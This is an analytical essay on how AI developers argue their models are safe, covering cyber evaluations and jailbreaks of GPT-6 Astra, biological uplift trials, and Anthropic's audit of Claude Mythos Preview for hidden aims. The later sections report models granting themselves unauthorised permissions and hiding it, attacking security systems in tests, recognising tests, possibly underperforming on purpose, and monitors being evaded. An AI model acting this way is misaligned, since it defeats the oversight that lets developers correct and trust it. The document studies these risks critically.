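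A single jailbreak that works on every request can also defeat a model with a high average refusal rate. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert testers found a jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Astra has other protections besides its refusals, including classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse) and a stricter refusal policy for suspicious accounts. If the classifiers caught 90% of what the model failed to refuse, only 0.85% of the jailbreak attempts would get through. As in the pharmacy, this multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and attackers will look for requests that get past both. The most useful evidence would come from skilled outsiders who attack the complete system over a long period.

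OpenAI also restricted access, at first letting only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. A wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Restricting access supports the safety case only if OpenAI vets these users well and notices when somebody steals or lends an account. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

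To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests, which readers would need to calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate of attempts. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

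*Path to Astra* also doesn't give a figure for the residual risk or say how much would have been too much. The Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework and recommends the safeguards, consists of OpenAI leaders. AISI could check Astra's capabilities from outside the company, but OpenAI itself judged whether the residual risk was acceptable.

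## Biological risk when tests cannot settle the question

OpenAI could test GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks by letting it attack practice systems. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for biological weapons, and the nearest substitutes are slow, expensive and hard to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra protections against biological misuse, although neither company had established that its model was dangerous. Whether those protections were justified depends on what the best available experiment can show and how much evidence of danger should be required before acting.

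### Why measure people

Uplift is the help that a model gives people, and measuring it means comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. Exam questions measure only the model's own performance. A model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use to a novice, who may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, or may understand a correct one but lack the manual skill to carry it out. The score also doesn't account for what the novice could have found with a search engine.

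In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the model. If volunteers chose for themselves, the more determined ones might pick the model, and the effect of their determination would look like uplift. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in results too large to be chance is probably due to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that AI organisations don't agree on what uplift means. OpenAI has used the word for a gain from one version of a model to the next, which involves no human participants.

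Until recently, human uplift trials were rare and small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude whose safeguards it had removed. Writing such a plan is also much easier than carrying it out.

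### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to include physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stand in for stages of producing a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who marked the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

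Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools the results of all five tasks. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have somewhat lowered novices' success rate or more than doubled it. Records of partial progress favour the AI group more clearly. The researchers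 tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI.

The benefit was much larger on computer-based problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is almost the same as the high end of the laboratory trial's. However, accuracy on written problems is different from success at a bench, and ten participants in the computer-based study alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern instead of being assigned at random. The gap is still consistent with the idea that models help most with what people can write down. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as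 more helpful than any single AI model.

### One result, three uses

A scientist studying whether the models helped would correctly report that the trial found no significant difference in the main outcome. But that finding describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

To show that the models were safe, a developer would need evidence that rules out a dangerous amount of uplift, and the trial was too small to provide it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing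 the main result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The pooled estimate is more informative because it makes an uplift of more than 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. That should reassure someone who would worry only about a tenfold improvement, but not someone who would worry about a doubling.

The result is also out of date for decisions about current models. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended.

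In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks to see whether better models might have changed the outcome. They looked at a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but according to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable plan in their final attempt. Twelve people went on to succeed at the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Some of those who planned badly might have failed at the bench anyway, but bad advice was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, though not a measurement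 of it.

### Inductive risk

Anyone who draws a conclusion from such evidence may wrongly judge a model dangerous or harmless. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

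In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended this argument from the final conclusion to the steps that lead up to it. She discussed research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling doubtful growths malignant makes needless regulation more likely, while calling them benign makes harm to the public more likely.

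Significance tests involve a similar choice, because a stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a cut-off of 0.005 for new claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. This makes sense in a journal, where a false discovery can mislead other researchers for years. But by a rough calculation, a safety assessor who applied that cut-off to a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

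### How likely must the danger be?

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and C the loss from putting a safeguard on a harmless one. Assume for now that the safeguard works perfectly, and count only the losses from these two mistakes.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguard | 0 | C |
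| Leave it off | L | 0 |

Adding the safeguard has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and leaving it off has an expected cost of pL. The developer should add it when

(1 − p)C < pL

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), so the condition is

p > C/(C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A developer who waits until danger is more likely than not therefore treats a needless safeguard as no better than a missed biological threat.

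Real safeguards sometimes fail. If this one prevents only half the loss, L counts for half as much and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%.

The rule shows why "no significant difference" need not change a decision. Suppose an assessor starts out 20% confident that the models double the odds of a novice finishing, and regards that as dangerous. If the models do double the odds, there is a 64% chance that the trial will find no significant uplift. If they make no difference, the chance is 95%. By Bayes' rule, a result that is not significant lowers the assessor's confidence to

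(0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The actual counts, with the AI group slightly behind, are stronger evidence than the verdict alone and lower the figure to about 10%. That is still ten times the 1% threshold, so the assessor can accept the trial's main finding and keep the safeguard.

The trial did not measure L or C, which are hard to estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biologists how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a later trial in which AI models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

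If the forecasts are right, raising the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.3% to 0.7% adds $4 billion a year to the expected loss. At an illustrative cost of $40 million a year, a safeguard would then be worth adding once the probability of fivefold uplift passed about 1%. But the forecasts are shaky. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, and the median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to finish. An outbreak would also mostly hurt the public, while the developer and its customers pay for the safeguard, so a company that considered only its own losses would wait too long to add it.

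### Should scientists just report the probability?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument. He thought scientists didn't need to accept or reject hypotheses, and should instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people act on that probability according to their own stakes. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a vaccine from a particular batch, and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey, can start from the same probability and reach different decisions. On this view, Hong and colleagues should publish their estimates, and a developer or regulator should supply L and C.

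Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 14% has accepted the claim that the probability is 14%, which may also be wrong. His argument isn't very strong on its own, since the scientist could also report uncertainty about the probability. Douglas's argument is harder to answer, because researchers make many debatable choices before they have any probability to report.

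Several choices about how to analyze the uplift trial seem defensible, but they change the evidence that a decision-maker sees. On one core task, the AI group's advantage narrowly missed significance among everyone who enrolled (P = 0.059) but reached it among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The researchers lowered the pass mark for another task after the study had ended, though before they knew who was in which group. Rodriguez and colleagues' way of reading the notebooks nearly halved the number of people who counted as having planned correctly.

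Jeffrey's advice is still good practice, because readers with different stakes can redo the calculation if the researchers publish their intervals and explain their choices. But it works best when different people make the estimates and the decisions, and Anthropic and OpenAI each do both while also selling the model. Douglas sets a useful limit in her later book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009): values may affect how much evidence is enough, but they may not stand in for evidence. A company can reasonably weigh the drawbacks of a needless safeguard, but it can't treat its wish to launch a product as evidence that the product is harmless.

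### Acting before knowing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold when it released the model in May 2025, but it applied the stricter protections anyway. These protections included classifiers that block a narrow range of content about biological weapons, and measures to prevent theft of the model.

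The policy required Anthropic to strengthen its protections if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had been able to determine that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below. Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before.

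This resembles the decision rule, except that Anthropic gave no probability. A danger that it "could not rule out" might have had a 30% chance of being real, or a 0.1% chance. The company also wanted to practise running the protections before it needed them, a motive that didn't depend on how dangerous Opus 4 was. In the rule, this lowers C, because the company would learn something even from a needless safeguard.

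Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

The test results were mixed. The model beat OpenAI's earlier models on questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but scored below the median scientist with a doctorate. On questions meant to be obscure to anyone without practical experience, it would have ranked in the top fifth of experts. Seven specialists who tried the model thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but its mistakes could set a less experienced user back by months.

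OpenAI based its decision partly on the trend. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it. Five successive gains of 15%, for instance, would double a capability, and a company that compared each model only with the last might never notice. This is a good reason to compare new models with a fixed standard. Without one, the argument from the trend would justify a High rating for any model slightly better than its predecessor.

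Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used Claude Opus 4, so it is an unusually direct check on Anthropic's precaution. But participants could switch freely between several companies' models, and the results are compatible with anything from the models slightly hindering them to helping them a worrying amount. The trial therefore can't establish whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Given what Anthropic knew in May 2025, the precaution was reasonable if a missed danger would have been many times worse than the burden of the safeguards.

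### Known weapons and new ones

By 2026 Anthropic was using one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It had reached the same conclusion about the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 in June, but with less confidence. Anthropic called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

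If a new weapon could do more damage than a known one, L is larger for CB-2, and a smaller probability of danger should trigger action. An unclear judgment is then a reason for more protection. Anthropic's verdict could still fit the rule if more safeguards were very expensive, or if the existing safeguards for known weapons would also block most requests for help with new ones.

The verdict also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of company policies, describes a change in 2026. CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support, but it now covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. However, a model that made a moderately resourced team with expert support much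 faster, without replacing any specialist, might meet the earlier threshold but not the newer one.

According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still considers whether a model can meaningfully speed up experts. MCNAIR also notes that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. These are better suited than question sets to measuring help for experts, but a company can't easily repeat them for every new version of a model.

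### When to remove a safeguard

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to its earlier protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Under the decision rule, the probability of danger would first have to fall below C/(C + L). The assessor who began at 20% and acts at 1% would need evidence about 25 times more likely to appear if the models are harmless than if they are dangerous. A trial that found no significant uplift would provide such evidence only if it had about a 96% chance of detecting the danger. At completion rates like those of 2025, the trial would need roughly 600 people in each group, about eight times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had.

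A new trial meant to justify relaxing a precaution would also need participants who use the models well. In the 2025 trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might practise for much longer. More practice might not help, since participants who used the models more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could check, but the new trial should not assume that.

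New models may be released faster than researchers can run such trials. But a reassuring result for a strong model would also apply to weaker ones, provided they were no better at any of the relevant steps. Trials could therefore justify removing safeguards from older models even if the newest models remained untested. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected only 7% of the AI group to finish if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are a poor substitute for running the trial again, because the respondents were so far off about the first one.

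Evidence about the safeguard can also change the decision. If classifiers block a lot of legitimate research, C is higher than the company assumed. Anthropic addresses this by exempting organisations it has vetted, which lowers C but keeps the safeguard for everyone else. Evidence that a safeguard doesn't work weakens the case for keeping it, although improving it may be the better response. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

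A company may also relax its precautions because of what its competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Attackers could then use the other system, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Without that last condition, companies could cite each other's lapses to drop safeguards without showing that their models were safe.

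## Anthropic's assessment of hidden aims in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's biological safeguards protect against people who would misuse its models, but a model might also do harm that nobody asked for, such as secretly undermining the safety research its developers assign it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses this risk for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company. Anthropic concludes that the model is unlikely to pursue harmful aims of its own, and that the company's tests and monitoring would probably have revealed them.

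Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions. Here, "harmful aim" is shorthand for processing behind a model's actions that keeps steering them towards a harmful result.

### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic separately assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed, because a misaligned model does damage only if both happen. It considers six ways the model could cause harm from inside the company: doing poor work on safety research in general, sabotaging particular safety projects, planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company, and running unauthorised copies within it. Anthropic has "moderate confidence" that the model would attempt none of these. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

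Neither phrase is a probability, and "moderate confidence" could mean 80% or 95%. The overall risk can still be much smaller than the chance that the model has hidden aims, because monitoring gives the company another chance to stop an attack. But as in the pharmacy example, testing and monitoring may not fail independently, because a model that could hide its aims from testers would probably also be good at hiding its actions from monitors.

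In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) sketched how a developer might argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe by scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned aims). The developer could argue that the model cannot scheme, that its scheming could not do serious harm, or that controls would stop it. Evidence that the model is aligned could add support. They warned that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

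By April 2026 Anthropic could no longer rely on Mythos Preview being too weak to do harm. It thought the model might be capable of every task the six routes require, given enough computing power, no monitoring, and the chance to retry after failing. Its argument therefore depends on the model being well behaved and bad at keeping secrets, and on the monitoring around it.

Anthropic assesses hidden aims by elimination. Testers found no sign of hidden harmful aims, so either the model has none, it concealed them, or nothing in the tests triggered them. Anthropic thinks concealment is unlikely because the model lacks the skill. It also thinks its assessment probably covered the situations that matter, since it drew on the model's real work inside the company, which probably included opportunities for all six kinds of harm.

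Anthropic is more confident that Claude Mythos Preview lacks some kinds of harmful aims than that it lacks others. A "coherently" misaligned model would pursue the same aim across most of what it does, even if it looked harmless on the surface, so testers would have many chances to notice it. A model with "context-dependent" misalignment would be safe nearly all the time and harmful only in rare circumstances, so thousands of good results might be little evidence against it. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous, and acknowledges that its audit is weaker evidence against the context-dependent kind.

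### The evidence

| Source of evidence | What Anthropic found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models | No warning signs of coherent harmful aims after release | Mythos Preview is a larger jump in ability than earlier releases |
| Checks on training tasks | No task that seemed to reward seeking power | An early version of the same model scored the tasks, though people reviewed the highest scores |
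| Monitoring of training | Cheating on tasks, but no unexpected coherent aims | Some kinds of misalignment leave no trace in training data |
| Alignment audit | Reckless behaviour, but no hidden aims | The model may recognise tests |
| Monitored use by staff | The same recklessness, and rare attempts to conceal it | Staff may later use the model in new ways |
| Tests of secrecy | The model usually gave itself away | A model with something to hide might fail on purpose |

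Anthropic found one important fault in Mythos Preview, its recklessness. When the model meets an obstacle, it occasionally ignores instructions and takes damaging shortcuts to finish its task. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an incident in which an early version inserted code to give itself permission for an edit it should not have made, then covered its tracks and called this tidying up. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found patterns associated with concealment.

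Anthropic reports that such dishonesty appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, though this counts only what its automated monitoring caught. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, before Anthropic added training to discourage such behavior. Anthropic believes the model was trying to complete its assigned work and had no hidden aim. That seems the most likely explanation, but it is a judgment about motive, and the incidents show that the model can sometimes conceal what it is doing.

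Anthropic also made a technical error in training that affects the evidence. Models like this one write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check that text for signs of misbehavior. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but the error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The company does not know how much this changed the model.

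### When a model can recognise a test

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes evaluations for signs of misalignment as "still nascent". These evaluations are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, because a model with harmful aims has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test. A model without such aims would also behave well, so good behaviour would not show which kind of model was being tested.

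Test results can lose much of their value as evidence even if the model recognises only a minority of the tests. harshitrathod (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests. Discarding those transcripts and relying on the other 71% would be a mistake, because the scenarios that offer the greatest temptation, such as an unguarded chance to escape, are also likely to look the most artificial. The 29% may therefore include many of the tests that would have been most revealing.

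Anthropic addresses evaluation awareness mainly with data from real work. Its staff had used the model widely, and Anthropic calls the resulting data "inherently immune" to this problem. The tasks were real, so the model's behaviour on them is direct evidence of how it behaves at work. But a model might still suspect that somebody is watching, and ordinary work presents fewer extreme situations than a good test.

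In Anthropic's other check, "realism steering", researchers suppress the internal signals they associate with the model recognising a test, then see whether it behaves worse. Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, but its tendencies towards deception and seeking power changed little. This result is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a hidden aim, and did not apply it in its most realistic audits.

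A model can also mistake reality for a test. In an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic explains that evaluators had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, said it believed it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was not. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real can therefore do harm by mistaking a real environment for a simulation, even if it has no hidden aim.

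### Can the model keep a secret?

If Mythos Preview could not hide an aim for long, Anthropic would not need every test to be convincing, because the aim would show up somewhere. Anthropic tests how well the model can hide an aim by giving it a visible task and a secret one, while a monitor looks for signs of the secret task. On one such test, SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected 3.8% of the time when writing long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. That is still low for a model that would have to stay undetected over months of heavy use.

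A model with hidden aims would have an incentive to do badly on a test of its ability to hide them. Anthropic answers that the scores improve plausibly from one generation to the next, and that it would be hard for a model to fake a result that fits the trend. But Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on two other tests of covert ability, which surprised Anthropic. In one transcript from a separate evaluation, the model deliberately chose a lower-scoring answer to appear less suspicious. A single transcript is little evidence of a general strategy, and Anthropic still thinks it unlikely that the model underperformed on purpose in the secrecy tests.

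The tests may also have made the secret unrealistically hard to keep, since the instructions describing it were in the model's context while it worked. A model whose aim came from training would not need those instructions, and might more easily avoid mentioning the aim. Anthropic acknowledges this and has only moderate confidence in its conclusion about secrecy.

### What a clean result is worth

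Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined Anthropic's reasoning in July 2026. She defines an assessment's reliability as the chance that it would detect misaligned aims if they existed. She finds little evidence that Anthropic's assessment is reliable, but broadly accepts its conclusion because she considers the prior probability of misaligned aims, before looking at the test results, to be low.

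Bayes' rule shows how these two judgments fit together. Let m be the prior probability that the model has harmful aims, and d the chance that the assessment detects them if they exist. Assume that it never raises a false alarm. A clean result can then come about in two ways: the model has harmful aims and the assessment misses them, with probability m(1 − d), or it has none, with probability 1 − m. The probability of harmful aims after a clean result is

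m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)]

With an invented prior of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, this is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5%. With a detection rate of 50%, it is 0.025 / 0.975, or about 2.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior probability of harmful aims | No test | Clean result, 50% detection | Clean result, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
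| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 4.1% |

If someone initially sees a 5% chance that the model has harmful aims, a clean result from a test that detects only half of such aims raises their confidence that it has none from 95% to 97.4%. Nearly all of that confidence was there before the test. A sceptic who started at 50% would need a test with a detection rate of about 97% to reach the same confidence. People who agree about the quality of Anthropic's tests can therefore still disagree about how likely the model is to have harmful aims.

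The argument then depends mostly on the prior. Anthropic bases its own prior partly on earlier models, which showed no signs of coherent harmful aims in wide use. It also tried to create misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment, but it ran those experiments on much weaker models. The evidence from earlier models also depends on the claim that they were unable to conceal harmful aims. If that claim is wrong, the same blind spot weakens both the prior and the new assessment.

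The same caution applies to combining different kinds of evidence. If two methods each detect half of all harmful aims and fail independently, finding nothing with either would reduce the 5% prior to 1.3%. If they miss exactly the same models, the second method adds nothing to the first, and the prior falls only to 2.6%.

A single detection rate also doesn't account for how well a model hides its aims. Suppose the 5% is made up of a 4% chance that the model has harmful aims and hides them badly, and a 1% chance that it has such aims and hides them well. If the assessment would catch 95% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, a clean result lowers the total to about 1.1%. More than four-fifths of that remaining risk comes from models that hide their aims well, which are the hardest to deal with.

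Anthropic saw deception and recklessness in Mythos Preview and concluded that they came from something other than a hidden aim. Detecting a hidden aim requires interpreting warning signs correctly as well as finding them, so an assessor who too readily accepts an innocent explanation lowers d.

### Planting flaws and looking for them

Nobody can measure how often audits detect naturally misaligned models, because nobody has a collection of models known to have developed hidden aims naturally. Researchers instead make "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate flaw, and check whether an audit finds it. Anthropic describes the following studies.

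| Model | What researchers did | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Trained it to be subtly misaligned and hard to catch | Human investigators identified the problem and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gave it ten odd behaviours, one at a time, through written instructions | An automated auditor found 7 of the 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Trained them using realistic variants of Anthropic's normal process | The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
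| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained them to undermine Anthropic, but not to conceal it | A person and an automated auditor caught all three and cleared two harmless models |
| The most recent model | Trained it to put flaws into code only under certain conditions | The audit missed it |

The closest figure here to a detection rate is seven out of ten, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Starting from the 5% prior, a clean result would lower the probability of harmful aims to 3.3% if the detection rate were 35%, or to 0.4% if it were 93%. One of the three failures involved a model that passively did poor research, which is close to one of the dangers Anthropic worries about most.

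The studies also cast doubt on the assumption of no false alarms. When people briefly reviewed the Sonnet 4 results, they found some concerning behaviour in the comparison models too, though less of it, as a side effect of how Anthropic had trained them. If half of all harmless models set off an alarm, a clean result at a 90% detection rate would leave about a 1% probability of hidden aims, instead of 0.5%.

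The latest failure is informative because the model was harmful under conditions that could plausibly arise in real use. Anthropic points out that its monitoring of real use detects the behaviour, and that its checks on training data would have flagged the data that produced it. It also says that the behaviour would not have appeared when staff used its models as they currently do. This is a reasonable defence of the company's whole system, but in making it Anthropic concedes that the audit can miss a dangerous model, and that a change in how people work could trigger a problem nobody has seen.

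It is hard to know whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the models with planted flaws were weaker than Mythos Preview, and researchers extensively optimised only the Haiku model to hide its flaw, which suggests that the results overstate how well the audits work. A natural flaw would also have survived long training that penalises visible misbehaviour, so it might be better hidden. On the other hand, researchers chose the most recent planted flaw because it would be hard to audit for, and ordinary training might never produce anything like it.

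Mythos Preview's own recklessness provides a more natural check. Anthropic did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. The evaluation suite missed the most concerning behaviour of that early period, which came to light when the model was watched doing complex work inside the company. Anthropic had held a 24-hour alignment review before using the model widely inside the company, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026). Many tests can be run in a day, but they cannot reproduce weeks of varied work.

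### If harmful aims escaped the tests

Monitoring is meant to catch problems that testing misses. Anthropic uses another Claude model to review much of the work Mythos Preview does for staff, and researchers read about 50 of the most suspicious records a week. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system. One human-designed strategy got past the monitor almost every time, and Anthropic already knew of weaknesses at least as severe as any new ones the exercise found. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit these weaknesses because it does not know about them and gets no feedback to learn from. The monitoring therefore depends partly on secrecy, and it gives weaker protection against a model that someone has told about the weaknesses.

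Anthropic also expects that a model which attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance to catch it. Its supporting calculation assumes a model that has many good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently, averaging one attack in total. Such a model has a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking exactly once, and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. Anthropic observes that "never" and "more than once" add up to 63%. But if the model attacks at all, the chance that it does so only once is 37/63, or about 58%. To support its expectation of repeated attacks, Anthropic would need evidence that the model would attack more often than the calculation assumes, and the calculation does not provide it.

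### The Risk Reports and their reviewers

The April update belongs to a series whose format Anthropic tried out in 2025. METR and an internal team reviewed the result, and both accepted the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) then used the same three supporting claims: that harmful aims were unlikely from the start, that the alignment assessment found none, and that the model could not undermine that assessment.

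METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report. Its main disagreement was about how well the assessment could detect misbehaviour. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could be more. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Mythos Preview had no such record of public use, since Anthropic had released it only to selected customers.

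The commentator thezvi takes a similar position in *Claude Mythos*, confident that Anthropic is right about this model but doubtful of the tests. The post argues that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all of them, and that the failed exercise confirms this. When reviewers accept a verdict but doubt the tests, as thezvi and Pan do, their agreement is not independent evidence that the tests work, because they are relying on their own view of how likely harmful aims were in the first place.

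METR was more critical of another part of the February report, on the risks of AI automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. That review did not cover Mythos Preview, but it shows that METR was willing to reject an argument.

METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR could publish without the companies' approval, though each company could withdraw silently or remove its own confidential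 information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions.

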